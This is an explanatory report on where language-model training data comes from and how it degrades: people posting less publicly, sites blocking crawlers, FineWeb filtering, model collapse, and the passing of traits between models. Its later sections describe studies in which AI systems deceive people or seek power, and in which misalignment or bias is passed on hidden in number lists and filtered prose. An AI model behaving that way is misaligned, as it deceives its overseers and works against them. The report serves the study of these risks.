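Whether knowledge collapses depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how sharply people cut their effort as AI improves. With an elasticity of 0.5, AI that is 1% more accurate reduces effort by about 0.5%. If the elasticity is low, perhaps because people are curious or are professionally expected to work problems out, knowledge doesn't collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate the elasticity. Stack Overflow's decline fits a high elasticity and Reddit's stability fits a low one, so a single value for all of society would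 probably be misleading.

Kallel and El Louadi object that the model leaves out what people do with the effort they save. A programmer who no longer spends an hour on an error message might solve a harder problem and publish the solution. Workplace studies show that AI makes customer-support staff and professional writers faster, but they don't show whether these workers use the saved time in ways that add to public knowledge. If people generally did, the mechanism would fail. It would also fail if AI systems themselves added enough to general knowledge, which the model assumes they can't.

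People may also be reasoning through the same problems in private chats or on company wikis, which counts of Stack Overflow questions don't include. This is a good objection to the claim that people think less, but what they write there still isn't public. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that chats belong to the company that runs the chatbot. A company with many users could therefore learn from their conversations while its competitors lose the public questions they would have trained on.

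The missing questions may matter less than their number suggests, because if a chatbot can answer a basic question from what is already in an archive, another public copy of the answer would have added little. This reasoning doesn't apply to new software. KIberblick notes that hardly any public questions and answers about new frameworks and versions now appear, and that it's unclear whether models can make up for this with documentation and code. Private chats also lack the dates on Stack Overflow answers and the comments in which users pointed out that an answer no longer worked.

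### Sites that turn crawlers away

Developers can't freely collect everything that people publish. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined the robots.txt files of the million sites that Chrome users visit most. By September 2025, 10.6% of the sites blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Only 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler. Popular sites were more restrictive, and a quarter of the top thousand blocked GPTBot.

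Blocking is most common among the news outlets whose text developers presumably most want. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check for 3,668 outlets. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55% blocked GPTBot, compared with only 4% of those rated low. Politically neutral outlets blocked it more often (58%) than left-leaning (20%) or right-leaning ones (4%).

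The blocking of crawlers may already be affecting training data. Outlets rated high for factual reporting supplied 0.46% of the tokens in FineWeb's first release from 2020 and 0.26% in its first release from 2025. Blocking could have caused this drop, but so could faster growth in other kinds of site.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked at FineWeb-Edu, a selection of FineWeb's more educational pages. They sampled addresses on popular domains and found that over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages where the site now blocks Common Crawl. Developers still have the old copies, but Common Crawl can no longer collect updates. The share may be lower for the whole of FineWeb-Edu, since less popular sites block crawlers less often.

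So far, the measured educational quality of new text hasn't fallen. The researchers took 10,000 passages from each FineWeb release since 2015 and scored them with the classifier that selects pages for FineWeb-Edu. The share of text that scored high enough to be selected rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. This may be because other sites have replaced the blocked ones. But the classifier gives high scores to passages that look like useful teaching material, and chatbots often write in that style, so some of the increase could come from machine-written text.

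A robots.txt file is only a request, so crawlers can ignore it. Tests in 2025 found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it, but text from a blocked site can still end up in training data. For example, if a site blocks OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, but not the separate crawler that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, its text can appear in a user's chat, and OpenAI could later train on that chat.

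Some sites that block crawlers will sell access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements while blocking those of other AI companies. Reddit also has a licensing agreement with Google, and Stack Overflow formed a partnership with OpenAI in 2024. A company that can pay can therefore still have plenty of human writing to train on when it is scarce for a university laboratory that relies on Common Crawl.

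Licences help less when people stop writing. The AI company pays the platform for text that users have already posted, so users have no new reason to post unless the platform shares the money or improves the site. Stack Overflow's agreement with OpenAI didn't stop the site's decline.

### What filters test and what they miss

Developers may also have plenty of new text without knowing which of it people wrote. Filters don't solve this problem, because their designers built them to find useful text rather than human text. Penedo and colleagues tested the steps in FineWeb's filtering by training small models on differently processed versions of the data and comparing their scores on benchmarks, such as tests of common sense and school science. They settled on this sequence, which is broadly similar to Olmo 3's:

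1. Software extracts the main text from each raw page and drops most menus and other boilerplate.
2. A blocklist removes adult sites, a classifier keeps pages that it scores as at least 65% likely to be English, and simple rules remove repetitive or badly formed text. About 36 trillion tokens remain.
3. Deduplication keeps one copy of each group of near-identical pages within a snapshot, which leaves 20 trillion tokens.
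4. Rules from an older dataset, C4, remove such things as placeholder text, cookie notices and pages containing curly brackets, which are common in computer code.
5. Three further rules remove a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they remove about 22% of the tokens in a test snapshot.
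6. Software anonymises email and internet addresses. The final dataset has about 15 trillion tokens.

The deduplication step shows why a reworded copy gets through. The software breaks each page into overlapping sequences of five words and calculates 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of 8. It treats two pages as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints match in at least one group. If s is the similarity of their sets of sequences, from 0 to 1, the probability of this is

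1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The probability is 77% for pages with a similarity of 0.75, 5% at 0.5, and less than 0.1% at 0.3. A thorough rewording leaves few five-word sequences intact.

Stricter deduplication doesn't always improve training data. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all the snapshots at once, models trained on the result hardly improved. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that survived was worse than the 90% they had removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Good pages apparently tend to stay online and reappear in later snapshots. The final version of FineWeb removes duplicates only within each snapshot, so an old human-written page can appear in it many times.

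The other rules mostly test layout and repetition. If someone posts ten lines of good advice about fixing a boiler but ends only one of them with a full stop, the page fails the punctuation rule. A chatbot's wrong advice passes that rule if it is written in complete sentences.

FineWeb-Edu also filters FineWeb's pages by educational value. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages on a scale from 0 to 5, trained a small classifier to imitate its ratings, and kept pages to which the classifier gave at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. A small model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 57% on ARC, a test of school science, compared with 46% for the same model trained on FineWeb. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, the score rose from 33% to 37%.

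But the selection also changes the mix of subjects. FineWeb-Edu contains relatively more about education and history than FineWeb, and less about business, entertainment and travel. The selection may therefore discard some rare human knowledge that a crawler could reach, such as a resident's notes on local bus routes.

Deliberate junk can also get through. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report finding a page in FineWeb that a tool had generated to trap AI crawlers.

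Adding a detector would remove more machine-written text, but also some human writing. Suppose a quarter of a new crawl is machine-written, and a detector catches 70% of that text but also flags 5% of the human text. Discarding everything it flags lowers the machine-written share from 25% to 9.5% and loses one in twenty human texts. Ibrahim and Zaki cite evidence that detectors are biased against people who write English as a second language, so filtering would lose more of their writing, and they may know things that few others have written about in English.

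For short texts, detection can be little better than guessing. Ibrahim and Zaki had four models reply to real Reddit posts and compared the replies with human comments. The detector Fast-DetectGPT would score a GPT-4o reply as more machine-like than a human comment 79% of the time. For the hardest model to detect, the figure was 55%, while guessing would give 50%. Another detector, Binoculars, did better but couldn't reliably recognise replies from two of the four models.

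The date a text was collected is a more reliable sign of human authorship than a detector's result. A developer can be fairly sure that people wrote nearly all the text in a crawl from 2021. But that crawl contains nothing about later software, laws or events. To cover those, a developer has to use text from years when both people and models were writing.

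## Whether training on machine-written text degrades later models

Anyone who trains a model on recent web pages also trains it partly on the output of earlier models. Many researchers fear that this will lead to model collapse, a loss of accuracy or variety. Small experiments reliably produce collapse, but usually by discarding all the human writing after the first round, which real developers have no reason to do.

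### How rare words disappear

Suppose a word makes up 0.1% of human writing, and a model learns from a sample of 1,000 words. The chance that the word is missing from the sample is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the word is missing, a simple model that copies the frequencies in its sample will never use it. If each later model learns only from the previous model's output, none of them can learn the word.

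A word that appears in the first sample can still be missing from a later one. If a word initially makes up one in every 1,000 words, and each generation learns from 1,000 words written by the previous one, the word is gone in 63% of cases after three generations and in 84% after ten. In the remaining 16%, it is on average about six times as common as at the start.

Larger samples protect this particular word, but rarer items can still be lost. Even in a sample of a trillion words, anything expected to occur once has a 37% chance of being absent. For something expected to occur ten times, the chance is only about 1 in 22,000. The rare words, facts and views in a body of text, called its tail, therefore disappear first.

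Real language models don't copy frequencies this exactly. They give some probability to phrases they have never seen, so a lost expression can return, but nonsense can also appear. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists three kinds of error that build up over the generations: chance gaps in the sample, models too simple to represent the real pattern, and training that fails to find the best fit. A model generating text at a low "temperature", a setting that makes likely words even likelier, also leaves many rare expressions out of the next model's training data.

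### The experiments that made the idea famous

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a normal distribution, or bell curve, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Their procedure starts with a set of numbers from a normal distribution and calculates their mean and variance, a measure of spread. It then draws equally many new numbers from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, discards the old numbers, and repeats. Over the generations, the mean drifts away from that of the original distribution, and the variance shrinks towards zero.

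The mean drifts because each generation starts from the previous estimate rather than the true mean, and adds its own error. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) describes this as a random walk. If the variance stays at 1 and each generation has n numbers, the expected squared error of the mean after t generations is t/n. With 100 numbers per generation, it is 0.01 after one generation and 0.1 after ten.

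The variance behaves more strangely. Each generation multiplies it by a random factor that is 1 on average, but such factors still tend to push it down. For example, a rise of 50% and a fall of 50% together leave 75% of the original. With 100 numbers per generation, the typical variance falls to about 37% of its original value after 100 generations. Yet when Xu and colleagues assumed a known mean and looked only at the variance, they found that its expected squared error was

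((1 + 2/n)ᵗ − 1) × σ⁴

where σ² is the original variance. This grows without limit. In nearly every run the variance vanishes, but in a few it becomes enormous, and those few dominate the average. An average error can therefore say little about what usually happens.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's OPT-125M, which was very small even for its time. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, trained the next version on its output, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts real text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that perplexity rose at first, then fell a little and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later versions mostly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced.

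The paper concluded that indiscriminate training on model output causes "irreversible defects", and the press made this sound more general than it was. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a 2023 *Scientific American* article that called AI-generated text "poisonous" to new models even in small quantities. But the experiment had replaced most or all of the human text, and a model whose error levels off at a higher value can still be useful.

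### Replacing old text and adding to it

New web pages usually add to the old ones instead of replacing them. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether this matters. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. They trained each next model from scratch, either on the new collection alone or on all the collections so far, including the original.

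With replacement, the models got worse at predicting the original kind of story. By the eighth generation, the largest model was writing phrases such as "how much she lovedk". With accumulation, the models predicted the stories as well as before or slightly better.

Accumulation also gives later models more training data, which could have explained the difference. The researchers therefore tested replacement with synthetic collections that grew just as fast. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

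TinyStories is an easy test of whether models lose rare words and facts, because stories for small children contain few of them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so the data treated as real was also synthetic. A similar experiment with photographs of faces had worse results. The error rose slowly even with accumulation, and the generated faces kept major features but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

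Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of several inputs. If there are d inputs and n examples per generation, and the random noise in the examples has variance σ², the first model's expected error is

E₁ = σ²d / (n − d − 1)

After t generations, the error is

- with replacement: E₁ × t
- with accumulation: E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

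The sum in the second formula stays below π²/6, or about 1.645, however many generations there are. By generation i, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data, so its noise moves the model only 1/i as far as it would alone. The error is a squared distance, so that batch adds a term of 1/i² to the sum.

| Generations | Error with replacement | Error with replacement by ever larger synthetic sets | Error with accumulation |
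|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

All the errors are multiples of E₁. In the middle column, the synthetic set grows in proportion to the number of generations, and the error still rises without bound. Xu and colleagues found that faster growth can prevent this. In their bell-curve example, doubling the set each generation keeps the expected error of the mean below twice that of the first generation, even without any human data. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the limit for accumulation to a large family of other statistical models.

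The limit holds even though no new human data arrives and the human share of the data falls to 10% after ten generations and 1% after a hundred. But by generation ten, the developer has ten times as much data and the error is 1.55 times E₁, higher than if the developer had kept the first model. If people had produced all of that data, the error would be about a tenth of E₁.

### Why a small synthetic share might halt progress

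Developers count on models getting better as they add data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that even a small fixed share of synthetic data would eventually stop this. For linear regression with many more examples than inputs, they found that the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of training examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² is the average squared difference between the synthetic answers and the true ones. More data shrinks the first part but not the second. A model trained on the mixture ends up a fraction p of the way from the true relationship to the synthetic one, so its predictions are off by about p × c, and squaring that gives the second part, p²c².

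Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 inputs. If 1% of the data is synthetic, the error can't fall below 0.0001, but this floor only starts to matter at around a million examples, when the rest of the error has shrunk to the same size. If 25% is synthetic, the floor is 0.0625, and the rest of the error shrinks to that size by 1,600 examples.

Dohmatob and colleagues warn that as little as 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the figure as 0.1%. In the formula, any fixed share of synthetic data puts a floor under the model's error, so neither figure is a threshold. Giving synthetic examples less weight in training lowers the floor but removes it only if their weight falls to zero.

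The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model is a linear regression or a simplified neural network, and its inputs follow a normal distribution.
- The synthetic share stays the same as the dataset grows.
- The synthetic answers never get closer to the truth, even if the models that produce them improve.
- All the synthetic examples are wrong in the same way.

If, contrary to the last assumption, the synthetic examples came equally from ten models with unrelated errors, those errors would partly cancel and the floor would be a tenth as high. Real language models share many errors, so their errors would probably cancel less.

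The formula also applies to some text written by people. Dohmatob and colleagues count any data as synthetic if it follows a different pattern from the test data, so human-written spam and outdated pages would also produce a floor.

To test the idea on language, the researchers trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, on simple stories mixed with its own imitations of them. With moderate amounts of synthetic text, the model improved more slowly as data was added. The researchers expect the improvement to level off eventually, but the experiment didn't reach that point.

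In the theory, larger models degrade more when the synthetic data is poor. This effect can reverse once a model has enough parameters to fit all its training data exactly, although extra size still doesn't remove the floor.

### Eight meanings of model collapse

Researchers who disagree about whether model collapse will happen are often talking about different things. Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers and found eight definitions, which fall into three groups:

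| What the definition concerns | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Error on real data | It rises drastically; it rises at all; or it grows without limit |
| Range of the output | Variety shrinks towards zero; the tail disappears; distinct groups vanish or blur together; or material appears that has no basis in the real data |
| Value of more data | The error no longer falls with more data as it would if all the data were real |

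A graph from a 2023 experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues shows an image generator's error doubling by the fifth generation and then levelling off. The team called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same graph showed that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

Definitions of collapse can also shift within one paper. Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as the loss of the tail, and late collapse as a stage when distinct groups blur together and the output barely resembles the original data. But Schaeffer and colleagues note that in the paper's bell-curve example, the average error grows without limit because the mean drifts, not because the tail disappears. The error of the paper's language model didn't grow without limit.

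Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate how long collapse would take. If each model copies the word frequencies in a sample of the previous model's output, eventually only one word will be left. The expected number of generations this takes is proportional to the size of the sample. They calculate that with the amount of text now available, people could train trillions of models before noticing a collapse. This is a good argument against predictions of total collapse, but rare items disappear much sooner. An item that occurs once in the data has a 37% chance of being lost in a single generation.

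They forecast that average error won't rise drastically or without limit, because developers add synthetic data to real data and keep improving their filters. But they expect models to lose some of the rarest material and some distinct groups within the data, though they don't know how much or how fast, and they warn that minorities could suffer most. They also think synthetic data may change how much models gain from more data.

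An average can hide such losses. Suppose 1% of the test text is in a regional dialect. If a new model's error doubles on the dialect and falls by 2% on everything else, its average error still falls by about 1%, so the model looks like an improvement.

The disagreement has continued. Xie and Hu write that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible and that recovery is nearly impossible. This makes sense for a series of models that no longer has access to any human data, but a developer who has kept an old web crawl can train a new model on it.

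### Tests closer to real training

The best evidence on realistic pretraining comes from Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. For their main comparison, they trained about 600 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their natural text was English from Common Crawl without quality filtering. They used Mistral 7B, a mid-sized model, to make three kinds of synthetic text:

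- web pages rewritten in clear, Wikipedia-like prose
- web pages rewritten as questions and answers
- new textbook chapters on subjects taken from web pages

The researchers trained each model on natural text, one kind of synthetic text, or a mixture of the two, then measured how well it predicted text from 15 existing collections, such as Wikipedia articles.

| Training text | Result compared with natural text alone |
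|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | Not clearly better |
| One-third rewritten pages | Same error 5 to 10 times faster, with large amounts of data |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| Two-thirds textbooks | Worse |
| One-third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

The researchers trained about 400 more models to look for the best proportions. The best share of rewritten pages settled at around 30%, while the best share of textbooks was often under 5% with small models and datasets. A larger model didn't necessarily write better training text. Pages rewritten by the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 were more useful than those from the 3-billion version, but those from the 70-billion version were no better and sometimes worse.

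Kang and colleagues conclude that the evidence on model collapse is mixed. They found no sign of it from training on web pages that a model had rewritten, but some from training on textbooks that a model had written. One likely reason is that a rewritten page keeps most of the information from its human author, while a model has to write a textbook chapter largely from what it learned in training.

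They also estimated the lowest error each mixture could reach with unlimited data and model size. For most of the mixtures, this error was lower than for natural text alone, while the formula for strong model collapse predicts a higher one. These estimates are extrapolated from fairly small models, so they are much less certain than the measured errors.

The comparison also favours synthetic text, because unfiltered web pages contain a lot of junk. The researchers compare rewriting to aggressive filtering. A carefully filtered collection such as FineWeb would have been harder to beat. The use of unfiltered pages may also explain why the formula failed here, since it assumes that natural training data follows the same pattern as the test data, and a raw crawl is quite unlike Wikipedia.

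The study covers only one generation, and its main measure is average error. The synthetic texts used a slightly narrower range of words than Common Crawl. That did little harm here, but the experiment can't show what would happen if the range narrowed a little more with every generation.

### Several models that learn from one another

Models trained on web text learn from competing models' output as well as their predecessors'. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) calls this an unintentional interaction, because no developer arranges it. Training on competitors' output could make collapse less likely if one model still produces kinds of text that another no longer does.

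Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this over ten rounds with two small models, OPT-125M and GPT-2, in separate experiments. They divided a set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of the same model and trained each copy on its part. The copies then wrote continuations of the passages. The researchers pooled and shuffled the continuations, divided them equally among the copies, and trained again.

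A single model did best at first, when it was trained on all the human text, but then deteriorated quickly. Groups of four copies had the lowest average error over all ten rounds. Groups of 16 started badly, because each copy was trained on so little text, and then improved. With a larger model (350 million parameters), the single model deteriorated even more, and groups of 16 did best over the ten rounds.

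Hodel and West also tried replacing 10% of the synthetic text with original human text in every round. This helped the single model most and narrowed the gap, but larger groups still came to perform better in later rounds.

Part of the benefit comes from the experiment's design, because each copy in a group of 16 trains on only a sixteenth of the synthetic text, which gives bad text less chance to harm it. In further tests, Hodel and West found that the amount of data couldn't fully explain the results. A bigger limitation is that their copies differed because they had learned from different text, while large developers all collect much the same web pages. Having several companies may therefore offer less protection than having several copies did in the experiment.

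In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) work out mathematically which models in such a network are at risk of collapse. They draw an arrow from each source of data to every model that learns from it. They say a model collapses if its error is much higher than it would be with the same amount of natural data. Whether a model collapses depends on whether its sources can be traced back to natural data or to some other source that never changes.

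For example, suppose that in every round model A learns from new human text, B learns from A, and C learns only from its own output. C collapses, but A and B don't, even though B never sees human text directly. If another model, D, learns from both B and C, it collapses too, because C keeps passing on its growing errors. The proofs cover linear regression and a broad class of other statistical methods, and the researchers also ran small tests with images. Neither the proofs nor the tests cover language models of the size that companies sell.

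### Synthetic data made on purpose and text found on the web

Many developers now deliberately train models on machine-written text. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe for language models that uses only synthetic data. This practice suggests that such text does not inevitably ruin models, since developers would otherwise be damaging their own products.

Synthetic data made deliberately for training can also help when it doesn't come from a stronger model. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) had a model generate further training text from a fixed amount of human text, without any text from a stronger chatbot. This improved the model's own pretraining by getting more out of the same human writing.

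These results don't apply to machine-written pages collected by a crawler. Someone who makes synthetic data knows which model wrote it and can choose the source documents, change the instructions, and train small models to find the best share of synthetic data to use. A developer who collects web pages has none of this control over the machine-written ones and often can't identify them. By the best estimate, about a quarter of web pages are machine-written, which is close to the 30% that worked best for Kang and colleagues. The similarity means little because their 30% consisted of rewritten pages that covered a broad sample of the web, while many machine-written pages online exist to attract search traffic or sell something.

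Developers can also check machine-written text before training on it. If a model writes 100 programs and the developer keeps only the 20 that pass a set of tests, the tests add information about which programs work that the unfiltered output lacked. People who post a chatbot's answers online also do some selecting, but they may pick an answer because it sounds convincing.

In some respects, machine-written web text may be less harmful than the text in the collapse experiments. Much of it comes from far better models than OPT-125M, and many people requested it for many different purposes. Schaeffer and colleagues expect its quality to keep rising as models improve. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their output may not necessarily include more of the tail.

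### Why continued progress doesn't settle the question

For years, developers have trained models on web text published after ChatGPT's release, and their models have kept improving. Claude Opus 5's training data, for example, includes pages collected as late as July 2026. If the web now held enough machine-written text to make new models fail suddenly, they would already have done so.

Slower damage is harder to rule out because so much else about how models are built has changed. Schaeffer and colleagues use Meta's Llama models as an example. The first version was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and the third on 15 trillion, while the number of processors used rose from about 2,000 to 16,000. Filters and post-training have also improved. Suppose these changes together cut a model's error by 30%, while machine-written web text raised it by 5%. The error would still be 26.5% lower than before,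 and nobody outside the company could tell that it might have been 30% lower.

Popular benchmarks also tend to test skills that many people care about, such as programming and mathematics. A model could improve at these while losing information about the customs of a small village or the vocabulary of an obscure trade.

Training identical models on crawls from different years would be a more direct test. The study by Kang and colleagues isn't such a test, because it doesn't compare natural text from before and after ChatGPT. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that newer web text scores slightly higher for educational quality, but they didn't train models on it.

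Even with equal amounts of text and the same filters, a model trained on a 2026 crawl could differ from one trained on a 2021 crawl for reasons other than machine-written text. For example, more news sites now block crawlers, and people write about different things. A better test would compare models trained on two versions of the same recent crawl. One version would leave out pages that a detector flags as machine-written, and the other would leave out the same number of unflagged pages on similar subjects from similar sites.

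Such a test would probably understate the effect, because the detector would leave some machine-written pages in the cleaned version. The researchers would also need recent human writing to test the models on, preferably from people who had agreed to write without AI. They would have to test knowledge of rare facts separately, since a loss there might not show up in the average error.

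## How claims and behaviour pass from one model to the next

A model can do well on every benchmark and still repeat something false that it picked up from another model. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) asked several models what they were, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. It may have learned this from web pages on which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT answers that its developer used in training, but Tian's test can't show which.

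Claims, habits and attitudes can reach a new model slowly, through training, or within minutes, through retrieval.

### Training on text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether models come to behave the way their training text portrays AI. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), they pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, and varied only the text about AI:

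- One model learned from unchanged web text.
- Another learned from web text without most of the pages about AI.
- A third also got synthetic documents in which AI systems deceive people, seek power or otherwise misbehave.
- The last got synthetic documents in which AI systems face the same temptations and behave well.

The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text. Other language models, including GPT-5 Mini, wrote them in formats such as news articles, research papers and stories.

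The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor serve the developers' goals or secretly serve the AI system's own. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model, addressed as an AI assistant, picks the bad action. The training text included synthetic documents about situations similar to those in some of the questions. The other questions test whether the effect carries over to situations that those documents did not cover.

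| Pretraining text | Score, situations covered by synthetic documents | Score, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the model trained on unchanged web text did only a little better than chance, and the 51% doesn't show that a model preferred to misbehave. The 9% does show a strong preference for the good action. But the test measures how the model expects an AI assistant to act. A model could learn that the AI in such stories makes the virtuous choice without becoming more honest in its own work.

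The comparison between the first two models is the most relevant to the web as it is now. Removing ordinary discussion of AI lowered the score by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other, which suggests that existing text about AI makes models expect worse behaviour from AI. But the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, which included far more than stories about evil robots. The researchers also trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the scores vary by chance.

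All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored 9%, and the one trained on unchanged web text scored 34%. Post-training had narrowed the gap between them from 36 points to 25. The documents about misbehaving AI had no such lasting effect. The model trained on them ended up with a lower score than the one trained on unchanged web text, perhaps because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train a model to avoid it.

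The extra documents about well-behaved AI lowered average scores on seven benchmarks by only 2 to 4 percentage points, so models of similar ability can differ a lot in attitude.

It is unclear how far these results apply to larger models. Commercial models go through much more post-training, including kinds that the experiment left out, and this could erase more of what they learned earlier. But Tice and colleagues cite evidence that the influence of pretraining grows with model size and the amount of data. The models in the experiment also picked one of two written options, which is weak evidence of what a model would do over hours of work with real tools.

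The timing of the text matters too. When the researchers added documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of base training, the score after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they added ten times as many documents throughout. A developer's choices late in training could therefore matter more than what people write about AI on the web.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Those documents describe AI behaviour openly. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can also pass on a trait through text that seems to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe the usual procedure:

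1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard answers that contain anything else.
3. They train another model, the student, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

When a student model is trained only on numbers generated by a teacher model that favours cats, it often names cats more than it did before. Cloud and colleagues passed on misaligned behaviour in the same way. They found that the teacher and student had to come from the same base model, and that nothing transferred between models that had started training from different random parameters.

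This probably happens because the same parameters have the same functions in two copies of a model. A change that makes the teacher favour cats also slightly alters which numbers it produces. Training the student to produce those numbers makes part of the same change to its parameters.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, worked this out for a simplified case. They represented the trait as a vector, a list of values added to the teacher's internal signals, and had an identical model try to learn that vector from number lists. After k training steps, the student has recovered approximately this fraction of each component of the vector:

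1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

Here η is the size of the training steps, and λ measures how strongly the component affects the numbers the model writes. If ηλ is 0.1, the student recovers 10% of the component after one step and 65% after ten. If ηλ is 0.01, it recovers only about 10% after ten steps. With enough steps, the student recovers every component that affects the numbers at all. A model with different parameters could learn to write the same numbers through quite different changes, which may have nothing to do with cats.

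The formula assumes that the student is trained on the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token. With those probabilities, a few hundred lists were enough to recover the vector almost completely. A web page contains only the words the model produced, which were selected partly at random. When Chen and colleagues trained students on the selected numbers alone, recovery was well short of complete even with tens of thousands of lists.

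In later experiments, a shared base model helped a great deal but wasn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students, mostly small Pythia models, on number lists. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any student trained on neutral lists did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in the animal's probability, successful runs only |
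|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models does occur, but the effect is usually tiny. The strongest cases with Pythia often required so much training on numbers that the student model became worse at ordinary language.

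Ordinary prose carries a bias between models more easily than numbers do. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) examined short answers written by models with a bias towards a subject such as the UK or Catholicism, after a filter had removed every explicit reference to that subject. Draganov and colleagues had already found that such answers still pass the bias on, even between Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT models. Jürß and Liò represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, subtracted the values for unbiased answers to the same questions, and averaged the differences. For GPT-4.1 with a bias towards the UK, the words closest to the result included "telly" and "bloke". The bias was not apparent in any single answer, but thousands of answers together shifted in a consistent direction that any model able to process English can learn.

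### What this implies for mixed web text

Hidden signals like those in number lists probably matter little for web text. A developer who trains a new model from scratch usually starts from new random parameters, so the model shares no base with the models that wrote its training pages. Those pages also come from many models with different quirks, mixed with human writing. When Hu and colleagues replaced more of the lists from the teacher that preferred cats with neutral ones, the student's preference for cats weakened. The requirement of a shared base is much easier to meet inside a company, where developers may train one version of a base model on the answers of another.

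Faint leanings in ordinary prose are more likely to pass through the web than signals that only spread between models with the same base. If one model leans towards the UK and another towards France, a crawl that contains text from both may teach a new model neither preference. Leanings that most assistants share, such as an impersonal tone, would add up. This is an inference from experiments in which every biased answer came from a single teacher model, whose text would be far more diluted in a real crawl.

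### When a model retrieves its own answers

Text that a model has just read can also change its behaviour, without any training. Tian had DeepSeek take over conversations that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had begun. A classifier correctly classified 97% of DeepSeek's replies as not Claude's when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but only 72% after it took over from Claude. When Tian had the earlier replies reworded in a third model's style, the new replies moved towards that style.

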